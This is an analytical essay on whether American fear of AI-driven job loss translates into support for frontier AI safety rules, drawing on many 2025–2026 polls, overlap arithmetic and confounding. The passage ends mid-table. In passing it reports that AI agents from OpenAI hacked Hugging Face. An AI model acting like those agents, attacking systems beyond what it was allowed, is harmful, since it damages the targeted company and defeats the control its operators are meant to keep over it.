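# Whether public fear of job loss translates into support for frontier AI safety rules

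## What it would mean for job fear to become support for safety rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build with very large amounts of computing power. Most American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and most think the government regulates AI too little. Members of Congress have proposed rules for frontier AI to prevent disasters, such as an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. Whether fear of job loss translates into public support for such rules depends on which rules and which fears are considered, and on what "translates" means.

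Job worry is concern that AI will destroy jobs, either across the country (national) or the respondent's own (own-job). Catastrophic-risk worry is concern that AI could escape human control or cause mass harm, up to human extinction. Safety rules are legal requirements meant to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, mainly testing before release, licensing, and pauses or bans on further development.

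### Testing, licensing, and pausing or banning

One example of a rule requiring testing before release is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer could not release or sell such a model without joining a federal testing program and handing over, on request, the model's code, training data and internal parameters. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet in the tests.

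Under licensing, a company would need a government permit before it could train or sell a frontier model, and the government could refuse or revoke the permit. Two recent federal bills and an executive order come close to this but don't impose it on developers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only have the energy secretary recommend licensing requirements later. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license the independent organizations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary government review of new models and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

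The clearest proposal for a pause and a ban comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill, which Sanders's office summarizes in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", including any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. As of mid-September 2026, Sanders and Casar had announced the bill but not introduced it.

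Existing laws in California, New York and Illinois are milder than mandatory testing or a ban. They center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Survey support for mandatory testing or a ban is therefore poor evidence of support for disclosure rules, and vice versa.

None of these rules directly protects a job. A model can pass every test for weapons knowledge or deception and still do a bookkeeper's work for less than a bookkeeper's wage. A licensed developer's customers would still be free to cut staff. A pause would stop the next model while employers kept adopting the ones already on sale. A pause might delay some job losses, and a lasting ban on systems that match people at most mental work would presumably keep out the systems best able to replace workers, but these would be side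 effects. Sanders and Casar cited loss of control and the danger of new bioweapons when they announced their bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Labor has only a marginal place in these proposals. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's testing program would study the likelihood of harms that include a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets," but nothing in the bill stops a company from replacing workers. Anthropic's own draft bill is narrower and would not let the government block a model over mass layoffs. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it, the government could block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or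 the model's escape from control.

The closest thing to an exception is a moratorium on new AI data centers that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. The conditions for lifting it include that AI be safe and that its economic gains benefit workers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Because the moratorium addresses both concerns, a poll question about it could not show whether a supporter was worried about safety or jobs.

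Job worry might still feed support for the other safety rules. The same companies are responsible for both dangers, and someone who dislikes AI for one reason may welcome any restraint on it. But a worker who fears for her job can ask for measures that address that fear more directly. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have made employers disclose certain AI-related layoffs, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the rules on catastrophic risk went to their own committee as the FRONTIER Act, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Congress can pass either kind of measure alone, and voters can support just one.

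### National worry and own-job worry

Two Quinnipiac University telephone polls of randomly dialed adults, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025, 2026), show how far apart the two kinds of job worry are. The first had 1,562 respondents in April 2025, and the second had 1,397 in March 2026. The trend tables in Quinnipiac University (2026) include responses to the own-job question going back to May 2023.

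| | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to decrease the number of job opportunities (all adults) | – | 56% | 70% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (employed adults) | 24% | 21% | 30% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI (all adults) | – | 69% | 74% |

In March 2026, seven in ten adults expected fewer jobs, while three in ten workers feared for their own and 48% of workers were "not concerned at all". Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, had called this pattern the "Workforce Paradox" a year earlier.

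Some of the gap comes from differences between the two questions. The national question is a forecast, and a respondent can expect fewer job opportunities without being much troubled by it. The own-job question measures concern about a harsher outcome, the respondent's job becoming obsolete. Differences in who answered each question explain little of the gap, because 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer jobs.

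The two measures also pick out different people. Generation Z were the most pessimistic about jobs in general (81% expected a decrease), yet only 26% of those in work feared for their own jobs, compared with 34% of employed millennials. White-collar workers were more worried about their own jobs than blue-collar workers, 32% to 22%. These comparisons are rough, with 800 employed respondents and a margin of error of 4.3 points for the whole group, but they are reason enough not to substitute one measure for the other.

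The regulation question was only whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. It didn't mention any specific rule or class of model, so a respondent who said no may have been thinking of faked videos or school essays. Both polls were also taken before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN links that incident to the burst of bills in Congress.

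### Four meanings of "translates"

The weakest claim is that the same people hold both views. Topline results, which give the share of all respondents who chose each answer to a question, can set limits on this overlap. If 70% of adults expect fewer jobs and 74% want more regulation, at least 44% must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 144%, and at most 70% can. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 52% would hold both by chance (0.70 × 0.74). So a headline that half the country both fears for jobs and wants AI regulated could be true without showing any connection between the two views. Finding the actual overlap requires a cross-tabulation, a table that breaks down answers to one question by answers to another.

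Association is the claim that people with more job worry support safety rules more than people with less. A cross-tabulation can show this too, but it cannot show why. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 figures, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs (78% to 61%) and much more likely to consider regulation insufficient (88% to 59%). Party could produce an association between the two answers even if no one's view of jobs had shaped their view of regulation. Employed Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to worry about their own jobs (24% and 26%). A regression addresses part of this problem by estimating how support varies with job worry among people who are alike in party, age, education and whatever else the survey measured. It should also control for worry about catastrophic risk, because someone who fears AI in general may report both worries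 but support the rules because of only one.

The causal claim is that raising job worry raises support, and testing it takes an experiment. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains how such experiments work for question wording. Pollsters randomly assign respondents to two versions of a question, which makes the two groups essentially identical, so a significant difference in their answers comes from the wording. To test job worry, a researcher would have a random half of the sample read about AI and layoffs, then ask everyone about a rule such as mandatory testing. The test works only if the reading raises worry. The reading may also raise anger at technology companies, in which case higher support would show that the message had an effect but not that worry caused it. Trends over time are weaker evidence. Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting fewer jobs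 rose by 14 points and the share wanting more regulation rose by 5, but the public was also getting all kinds of other news about AI that year.

Mobilization is the claim that worried people act, by signing a petition, giving money, calling a legislator or changing their vote. Evidence for it has to come from observed behavior, because self-reports are too favorable. Pew Research Center notes that respondents may overstate their charitable giving and how likely they are to vote. Whether people act depends heavily on salience, which is how important they consider an issue compared with other issues. Someone who consistently tells pollsters they favor a ban on superintelligence may never think about it when voting.

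An advocacy group deciding whether to talk about jobs needs to know whether fear of job loss causes people to support safety rules, and whether it moves them to act on that support. The group can use topline poll results only to work out the smallest and largest possible share of people who both fear job loss and support the rules.

### Ceilings and the habit of agreeing

A link between job worry and support for safety rules is harder to detect when large majorities hold both views. Suppose that 90% of respondents back a rule and 70% are worried about jobs. Even if every worried respondent backs the rule, the other 20 points of support must come from the 30% who are not worried. Two thirds of that group therefore back the rule too, and the gap between the groups can be no larger than 33 points. In general, where support *s* is at least as high as worry *w*, the largest possible gap is (1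 − *s*)/(1 − *w*). Experiments have a similar limit. If 90% of people favor a rule before reading anything, a frightening article can add at most 10 points. A small effect on such a question is therefore weak evidence that job worry does not matter. Researchers can make room for larger effects by asking how strongly people feel, or by using a forced choice between two stated policies instead of asking respondents to approve or reject one.

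The majorities may be smaller than they look. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and Pew Research Center reports that this tendency is stronger among the less educated and less informed. YouGov measured the effect in Britain by giving random thirds of a sample different questions about aid to Ukraine. When asked to agree or disagree that the government was not doing enough, 24% agreed. When the options were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". Leading wording had a larger effect in a separate experiment, where 38% agreed with a statement that gave border control as a reason for the United Kingdom to quit the European Convention on Human Rights, while 20% wanted to leave when asked a neutral question.

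Agree/disagree items are common in research on AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, asked people how far they agreed or disagreed that "AI requires regulation". Quinnipiac instead asked whether the government is doing enough, so its 74% is less exposed to the problem.

Respondents who agree with every statement can inflate support for AI regulation, but the larger problem here is that enough of them will create a false link between that support and job worry. They will agree both that AI will destroy jobs and that it should be regulated, whatever they believe. Careless respondents can have a similar effect. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced one relationship in an earlier study of political beliefs to inattentive and fraudulent answers, and concluded that attention checks alone did not fully solve the problem. This is a particular concern for opt-in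 panels, whose members volunteer and whose answers pollsters weight afterwards to resemble the population. Probability panels instead recruit by random sampling.

One remedy is to reverse the wording of some items, so that the answers of someone who tends to agree with any statement cancel out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did this in part. Its measure of support for slowing AI down averages responses to three statements, one of which, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", is scored in reverse. Its measure of support for banning advanced AI also uses three statements, but all of them begin "I support".

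## Majorities that want both workers protected and AI kept under control

About eight in ten American adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal of the US government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 members of a probability panel online and by telephone between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

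The poll is useful because the same people rated both goals on the same scale, but neither goal is a specific rule. A respondent who wants humans to control AI may want a ban on superintelligence, or only a doctor's sign-off on a chatbot's diagnosis. Protecting workers could mean limits on layoffs or money for retraining. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to trade one off against the other.

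Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could easily have called everything important, but they did draw some distinctions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, most adults also gave high ratings to minimizing environmental harm and growing the economy, while only about half did so for technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. So at most slightly under half of adults rated all six goals highly. As explained below, at least 60% must have rated both protecting workers and human control highly. At least one adult in ten therefore rated both of these goals highly and another goal lower. The rest of the overlap could come from people who would call any goal important.

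Democrats and Republicans barely differed in how they rated human control or worker protection, so party can't explain much of any link between the two ratings. In Quinnipiac's polls, by contrast, Democrats were more likely both to expect fewer jobs and to want more regulation.

The parties differed much more on the pace of AI. Labow reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About a quarter of adults thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. The 64% includes everyone who thought AI was moving too fast, whether they feared for jobs, feared that humans would lose control of it, or thought schools couldn't keep up.

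Some people think about both dangers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, said his top concern was job loss, including losing his own job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. He didn't call for any rule, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

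### Support for slowing AI down

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026 included a question closer to a pause, about slowing down AI development. Of 1,277 adults who answered online, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Almost a third were unsure or gave no answer. The margin of error is 3 percentage points.

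The result shows a wide lead for slowing down, but that doesn't amount to support for a law, since companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Some of the 55% may simply have been agreeing with the companies, because 69% of respondents had been following reports that leading AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. Most respondents also said that federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards. That is closer to endorsing safety rules, but it only addresses who should set the standards and leaves open whether a model that fails them could be sold.

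When the same poll asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose making sure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In AP-NORC's poll, where people rated goals without having to choose between them, nearly half of adults called competing with China highly important. Many people evidently value competition, but far fewer put it first when they have to choose. Neither poll made people choose between protecting workers and keeping AI under control, so neither can show which of those goals they would give up.

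Reuters' account of the September poll mentions no question about jobs. Respondents answered after the Hugging Face hack and in the same month that an Anthropic researcher quit over the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. News like that could produce a majority for slowing AI down even among people who aren't worried about job loss.

Ipsos had asked about jobs in a separate survey for Reuters in June. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with little difference by age, gender or education. That is well above the 30% of employed adults who told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about their own jobs, which must be partly because the household question also covers a spouse or a grown child and people without jobs could answer it. Different people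 answered in June and September, so no one can cross-tabulate the household worry with the view on slowing down.

### The most common fear and the most popular rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a much larger survey. YouGov conducted it among 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Anthropic (2026) found that 64% were worried about job loss, more than were worried about any other harm on its list, and that 71% thought the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI.

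Anthropic has an interest in these results. It sells AI and presents the survey alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing for frontier models, government power to block dangerous deployments, and measures to limit job displacement. Findings that the public fears job loss and wants the government involved make those proposals look popular. The company also chose the list of harms and decided what counted as "worried". However, YouGov collected the answers, Anthropic published an account of its methods, and some results are unflattering. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey.

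The sample came from YouGov's opt-in online panel. YouGov drew a separate sample for each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and weighted the combined results to match the population. The national margin of error is 0.6 points, but that covers only chance variation. Fifty thousand volunteers can still differ from people who never join survey panels, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

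The 64% also includes people who were only mildly worried. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted every answer from "somewhat worried" upward. Even on this broad measure, the only other harms that worried a majority were cognitive dependency (56%), meaning that people lose the ability to think for themselves, and misinformation (52%). Far fewer people worried about catastrophic risks, and a rogue AI that destroys civilization came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

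The 71% also sets a low bar because the question covered involvement in the *development* as well as the regulation of AI. A person who wants federal money for American AI research could say yes while opposing every safety rule. Navigator Research asked a narrower question in December 2025, as Anthropic's fieldwork was ending, and about 60% wanted more regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the figure was 66% by October 2026, with 12% wanting less.

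Majorities wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of the eight specific areas Anthropic asked about, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Liability for harm came third, at 49%. The most common fear was about jobs, but none of these three areas is. If any of the other five concerned employment, at most 49% wanted more than a minimal government role in it.

Part of this mismatch could come from how Anthropic measured worry and support for government action. It counted even mild worry, but it appears to have counted people as wanting government action only if they wanted more than a minimal role. It also listed 20 harms but only eight policy areas. The 64% and 56% figures therefore don't measure how many worried people want the government to act.

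An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll has more closely matched questions. In August 2025, Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives these results:

| | Economic side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | AI will put too many people out of work permanently: 71% | AI will have unpredictable consequences that people can't ultimately control: 67% |
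| Purpose for which government should regulate AI | Economic stability: 61% | Public safety: 68% |

Slightly more people were concerned about job loss than about losing control of AI, yet more wanted regulation for public safety than for economic stability. Since 71% were concerned about permanent job loss and only 61% wanted the government to regulate AI for economic stability, at least 10% of adults must have had the concern without wanting the regulation. By contrast, it is possible that everyone concerned about uncontrollable consequences also wanted regulation for public safety. The comparison is loose, because "economic stability" covers more than jobs and "public safety" can mean fraud or faulty cars as well as frontier AI. Still, it is some evidence that people don't simply ask for regulation of whatever worries them most.

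This may be because job loss looks less like a matter for regulators. A company that leaks private data or harms a child has done something wrong, and laws already cover both, but an employer who replaces a clerk with software has usually broken no law. People worried about losing jobs this way may want retraining or unemployment pay, or may think nothing can be done. If so, widespread and sincere worry about jobs could still produce little demand for safety rules.

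Worry about jobs may also lead people to support safety rules by making them distrust AI companies. Anthropic asked respondents to choose up to three steps that would best ensure AI is developed in humanity's interest. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm came first, at 47%, followed by prioritizing safety over growth, at 44%. Someone who expects to lose work to AI may well want its makers held responsible for the harm they cause, even harm unrelated to jobs. But under liability, a court makes a company pay after the harm has happened, whereas testing or licensing would have a regulator check a model before its release.

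Many people want rules for reasons unrelated to work. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed for the Associated Press's AP-NORC story, uses AI to prepare assignments and was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulating it. She cited children, teenagers and privacy, which match the top concerns on Anthropic's list.

Anthropic's comparisons between groups also give little sign that job worry and a wish for government involvement rise together. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI. A smaller group, those who use AI daily both at work and at home, were less worried than the public about every harm on the list, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, slightly more than the 71% of the public who did. If job worry were the main reason to want government involvement, support among these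 heavy users should have been lower. They were, however, much less likely than the public to say that AI development should be slowed or stopped.

Heavy users are also younger, more often male and more educated than the public, and they trust every institution more, including the government. Any of these differences could be hiding a connection with job worry. Still, their low worry went with less support for slowing AI down but no less support for general government involvement, which is a reason to consider the two separately.

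Only 27% of respondents to Anthropic's survey chose slowing AI development for safety, while 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll nine months later called a slowdown a good thing. Most of the difference probably comes from the question format. Anthropic's respondents could pick only three steps, so someone who favored a slowdown but preferred liability and two other measures would not appear in the 27%. Opinion may also have moved during those months, but other trends suggest a shift much smaller than this gap. Navigator Research's figure for more regulation rose by only six points in about the same period, and Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, against 50% a year earlier.

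### How many people must hold both views

Anthropic's toplines, like Quinnipiac's, limit the possible size of the overlap. The 36% who don't worry about job loss and the 29% who don't want the government involved make up at most 65% of the public, so at least 35% must both worry about job loss and want the government involved. The overlap can be at most 64%, and it would be about 45% if the two views were unrelated.

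If a share *a* of people holds one view and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both is at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. If the views were unrelated, the expected share would be *ab*.

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from its probability panel for ABC News and The Washington Post between October 9 and 13, 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, and two-thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

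| Poll | Two views | Least possible overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Protecting workers is highly important (about 80%); human control is highly important (about 80%) | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Protecting workers is highly important (about 80%); AI is developing too quickly (64%) | 44% | 51% | 64% |
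| Anthropic, late 2025 | Worried about job loss (64%); government should be involved (71%) | 35% | 45% | 64% |
| Ipsos, August 2025 | Concerned about permanent job loss (71%); regulate AI for public safety (68%) | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk to many jobs (65%); government isn't regulating enough (67%) | 32% | 44% | 65% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk to many jobs (65%); high risk of human extinction (33%) | 0% | 21% | 33% |

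AP-NORC's figures give the strongest result. About eight in ten adults rated worker protection highly, and about eight in ten rated human control highly, so a majority must have rated both highly, however the two answers are related. Even if each true share were 2.9 points below 80%, the margin of error, at least 54% would hold both views. The rounding in "about eight in ten" also makes little difference, because the minimum overlap stays above half as long as each share is above 75%.

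The ABC News shares who saw a high risk to jobs and a high risk to human survival add up to less than 100%, so it is arithmetically possible, though very unlikely, that no one saw both. In Anthropic's results, the 64% who worried about job loss and the 27% who worried about a rogue AI also need not overlap. A politician can therefore claim majority support for making both workers and human control a priority, but can't use these toplines to show that even a small group shares the two fears in their stronger forms.

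The ranges in the table don't show whether job worry goes with more support or less. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of people worried about jobs and 71% wanted the government involved, so the overlap could be anywhere from 35% to 64%. If it were 35%, then 55% of people with job worry would want the government involved, compared with 100% of everyone else. If it were 64%, all of those with job worry would want the government involved, compared with 19% of everyone else. Job worry could therefore go with anything from 45 points less support to 81 points more.

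Results by party don't narrow the range. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats worried about job loss and 79% wanted the government involved, so at least 46% of Democrats held both views. Among Republicans the figures were 62% and 68%, so at least 30% held both. Both parties therefore contain a sizable group with both views. But each floor is the sum of two shares minus 100, so averaging the floors by party size gives the national floor again. A breakdown can raise the national floor only if it finds a group in which the two shares add up to less than 100%.

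Each added condition also lowers the minimum share of adults who must meet all of them. In the AP-NORC poll, 20% of adults did not rate protecting workers highly, 20% did not rate human control highly, and 36% did not say AI was developing too quickly. If these groups do not overlap, they make up 76% of adults, so only 24% are certain to meet all three conditions. An advocacy group usually needs people who meet still more conditions, such as supporting a particular bill and caring enough to call a legislator about it. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy among the issues people wanted the president and Congress to prioritize.

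Combining polls to get around these limits usually gives weak results. In June, 53% feared a job loss in their household, and in September, 55% welcomed a slowdown. Those figures guarantee only that at least 8% held both views, and even that assumes that neither view changed over the summer and that the two separate samples represented exactly the same public.

Only a cross-tabulation can show how many people hold both views, and even questions from the same poll can't always be cross-tabulated. ABC News notes that it put several of its questions to only half the sample. If two questions go to different halves, no one has answered both. Where pollsters have made the comparison, the overlap can be larger than chance would produce. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), concern about jobs was especially pronounced among people who wanted the government to restrict AI.

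## People who expect job losses and people who want government to restrict AI

In three polls for CBS News in 2026, YouGov asked American adults about AI's effect on jobs and about the government's handling of AI. The same people answered both questions, so CBS could cross-tabulate the answers.

YouGov interviewed 2,500 adults between March 16 and 19 for the first poll. Large majorities expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and more people wanted government policy to restrict AI use than to promote it. People who expected fewer jobs were "relatively more likely" to favor restriction, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026).

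The link appeared again in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted between September 16 and 18. CBS News reported that concern about jobs was especially high among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects.

The May poll of 2,064 adults is weaker evidence because CBS linked the expectation of job losses to doubts about the government, not to a preferred policy. According to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two thirds of adults thought US government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and this group was especially likely to expect job losses. Some of them may want stricter rules, but others may think officials would botch any policy, which would be a reason to doubt licensing too.

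CBS describes all three links without giving percentages. In the CBS News (2026) tables for the May poll, 65% of adults expected fewer jobs, 18% expected more and 17% expected no effect. The tables break these answers down by gender, age, ideology, party, race and education, but not by answers to other questions. The CBS News (2026) tables on voting rules from the March survey use the same breakdowns.

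Without the percentages, "relatively more likely" could mean a gap of 5 points in support for restriction or a gap of 30. If about two thirds of the March sample expected job losses, even a gap of roughly 5 points would have been larger than chance usually produces. But the link is unlikely to be a fluke, since it appeared in two separate samples six months apart. It also can't easily come from respondents who agree with every statement, because the questions offered opposing answers (restrict or promote, increase or decrease).

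The jobs question also measured expectations for the whole country. CBS has separately asked workers about their own field. In March 2025, 42% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their field, but 39% thought it would make those jobs easier and only 26% thought harder, according to tables from CBS News (2025). Neither the March nor the September article reports whether people worried about their own jobs were more likely to support restricting AI.

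### Reading the table in both directions

The March and September statements are based on the same kind of table, read in opposite directions. In an invented example, 65% of 1,000 people expect job losses. Of those, 60% want the government to restrict AI, compared with 40% of everyone else.

| Invented figures | Want AI restricted | Don't want AI restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect job losses | 390 | 260 | 650 |
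| Don't expect job losses | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

The March statement compares people who expect job losses with everyone else. Of the 650 people who expect losses, 390 (60%) want government to restrict AI, compared with 140 (40%) of the other 350.

In the September statement, 53% of people want government to restrict AI. Of those, 74% expect job losses (390 of 530), compared with 55% of people who don't want restriction (260 of 470).

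If people who expect job losses are more likely than others to want government to restrict AI, then people who want restriction must also be more likely than others to expect job losses. The September finding therefore repeats the March finding in a new sample and doesn't show a second kind of connection.

The 74% is the share of restriction supporters who expect job losses. An advocacy group that read it as the share of people with that expectation who want restriction would overestimate its support by 14 points. The 74% also needs comparing with the 65% of all people who expect job losses, because most supporters of restriction would expect losses even if the two views were unrelated.

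The example also puts a limit on how much job worry could matter. If the whole 20-point gap were causal and everyone stopped expecting job losses, support for restriction would fall from 53% to 40%, so most supporters would still want restriction for other reasons.

### What else could link the two views

In March, CBS suggested that the wish to restrict AI "perhaps naturally follows" from views on jobs. In September, it attributed the call for restrictions to doubts that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own. Both explanations may be right, but a table comparing job expectations with support for restrictions can't show how much each contributes.

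Distrust of AI companies could even produce the whole link between expecting job losses and wanting restriction. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the invented example distrust AI companies, and that 85% of them expect job losses and 76% want restriction. Among the half who trust the companies, suppose 45% expect job losses and 30% want restriction. Suppose also that, within each half, people who expect job losses are no more likely than the others to want restriction.

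The distrustful half then contains 425 of the 650 people who expect losses but only 75 of the 350 who don't. So 60% of people who expect losses want restriction, compared with 40% of the rest, the same figures as before, even though job worry has not changed anyone's view on restriction. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two views are correlated because a third factor influences both. Distrust would have to be closely tied to both views to account for a 20-point gap, and a weaker third factor would explain only part of it.

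A pollster could check whether distrust of AI companies explains the gap by tabulating people who trust the companies separately from people who don't. If the gap vanished in both groups, distrust would be the likelier explanation. But distrust may come from job worry. In CBS News' May tables, 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. Comparing only equally distrustful people would hide the effect of job worry on those who distrust the companies because they think the companies want to replace workers.

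Wanting AI restricted could also lead people to expect job losses. For example, a parent who wants restrictions because of what AI does to children may readily believe other bad news about it, including forecasts of mass layoffs.

Party is another possible confounder and could account for some of the link that CBS reported in May. In the May poll, 74% of Democrats, 68% of independents and 56% of Republicans expected fewer jobs, while 80%, 76% and 47% doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. By a rough estimate from these figures, people who expected losses would be about 5 points more likely to doubt the government even if job expectations made no difference within any party.

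Party probably accounts for much less of the link between expecting job losses and wanting restriction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 59% of respondents wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation had the support of 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. If the parties differed as little on CBS's question, party would create a gap of only about 1 point between people who expect losses and people who don't. That estimate combines two polls with different questions and leaves out independents, but it would have to be badly wrong for party to matter much. CBS News also found in September that views on AI didn't closely follow age or partisanship.

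General pessimism about AI may explain support for regulation better than fear of job loss does. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. It found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one, while 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it.

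People who think AI will be bad for the country probably both expect it to cost jobs and want it regulated, so pessimism could produce a link between those two views. CBS found that people who expected job losses were gloomier about AI in general, which fits this explanation. But pessimism can't be the only source of support for regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 65% of adults said the government had done too little and 42% expected negative effects, so at least 23% said the government had done too little without expecting negative effects.

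As with distrust, it is unclear whether pessimism about AI or the expectation of job losses comes first, because some people may be pessimistic mainly because they expect job losses. Accounting for party, distrust and pessimism together requires a regression, which researchers have run on survey data from seven countries.

### Restricting use, slowing down and stopping

CBS's policy question was about restricting the *use* of AI, and much of its March article is about specific uses. People were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching the internet, but less comfortable with it diagnosing illnesses, preparing taxes or driving taxis. A respondent who wants the government to keep AI out of taxis wants a rule for the companies that deploy it, whereas testing, licensing and pauses would bind the companies that develop frontier models. Someone who wants the government to promote AI may still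 want dangerous models tested first.

The word "restrict" probably makes job worry look more closely connected to support for frontier safety rules than it is. A taxi driver who fears for his job has an obvious reason to want AI restricted, since a ban on driverless taxis would keep him in work, but he has no such reason to support safety tests. Job worry is therefore likely to be less strongly linked to support for testing than to support for restrictions on use.

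The September poll was more relevant to frontier AI. Most adults worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. According to CBS News, Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. They also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

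Those answers are more consistent with support for testing than for a pause. Testing delays a model's release, while a pause that applied only to American companies would give up the race with China that most respondents wanted to win. Some may want a slowdown only if China slows down too, but CBS doesn't report asking about that.

The lack of support for stopping AI doesn't show that people would reject the Sanders-Casar bill, because the bill would let them keep using the AI systems they already have. A respondent who uses a chatbot every day could support the bill and still tell a pollster that AI shouldn't be stopped.

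The CBS poll shows that most people who expect job losses don't want AI stopped. CBS's account doesn't give the exact share of adults who want it stopped, but a hypothetical example illustrates the pattern. If 65% of adults expected job losses, and 10% of adults wanted AI stopped and all expected losses, then about 15% of those expecting losses would want AI stopped (10 of 65). The other 85% would not, even though everyone who wanted AI stopped expected job losses.

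### The missing table on frontier safety rules

A search of tables from CBS News, YouGov and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found none that break down support for AI testing, licensing or a pause by how worried respondents are about jobs. Such a table would be the most direct evidence on frontier AI. Other pollsters may have published one, including Gallup and the AI Policy Institute, which has polled on testing and bans.

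YouGov has come close to having the necessary data. Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, it surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel and asked about several relevant views, according to YouGov (2026):

| View | Share |
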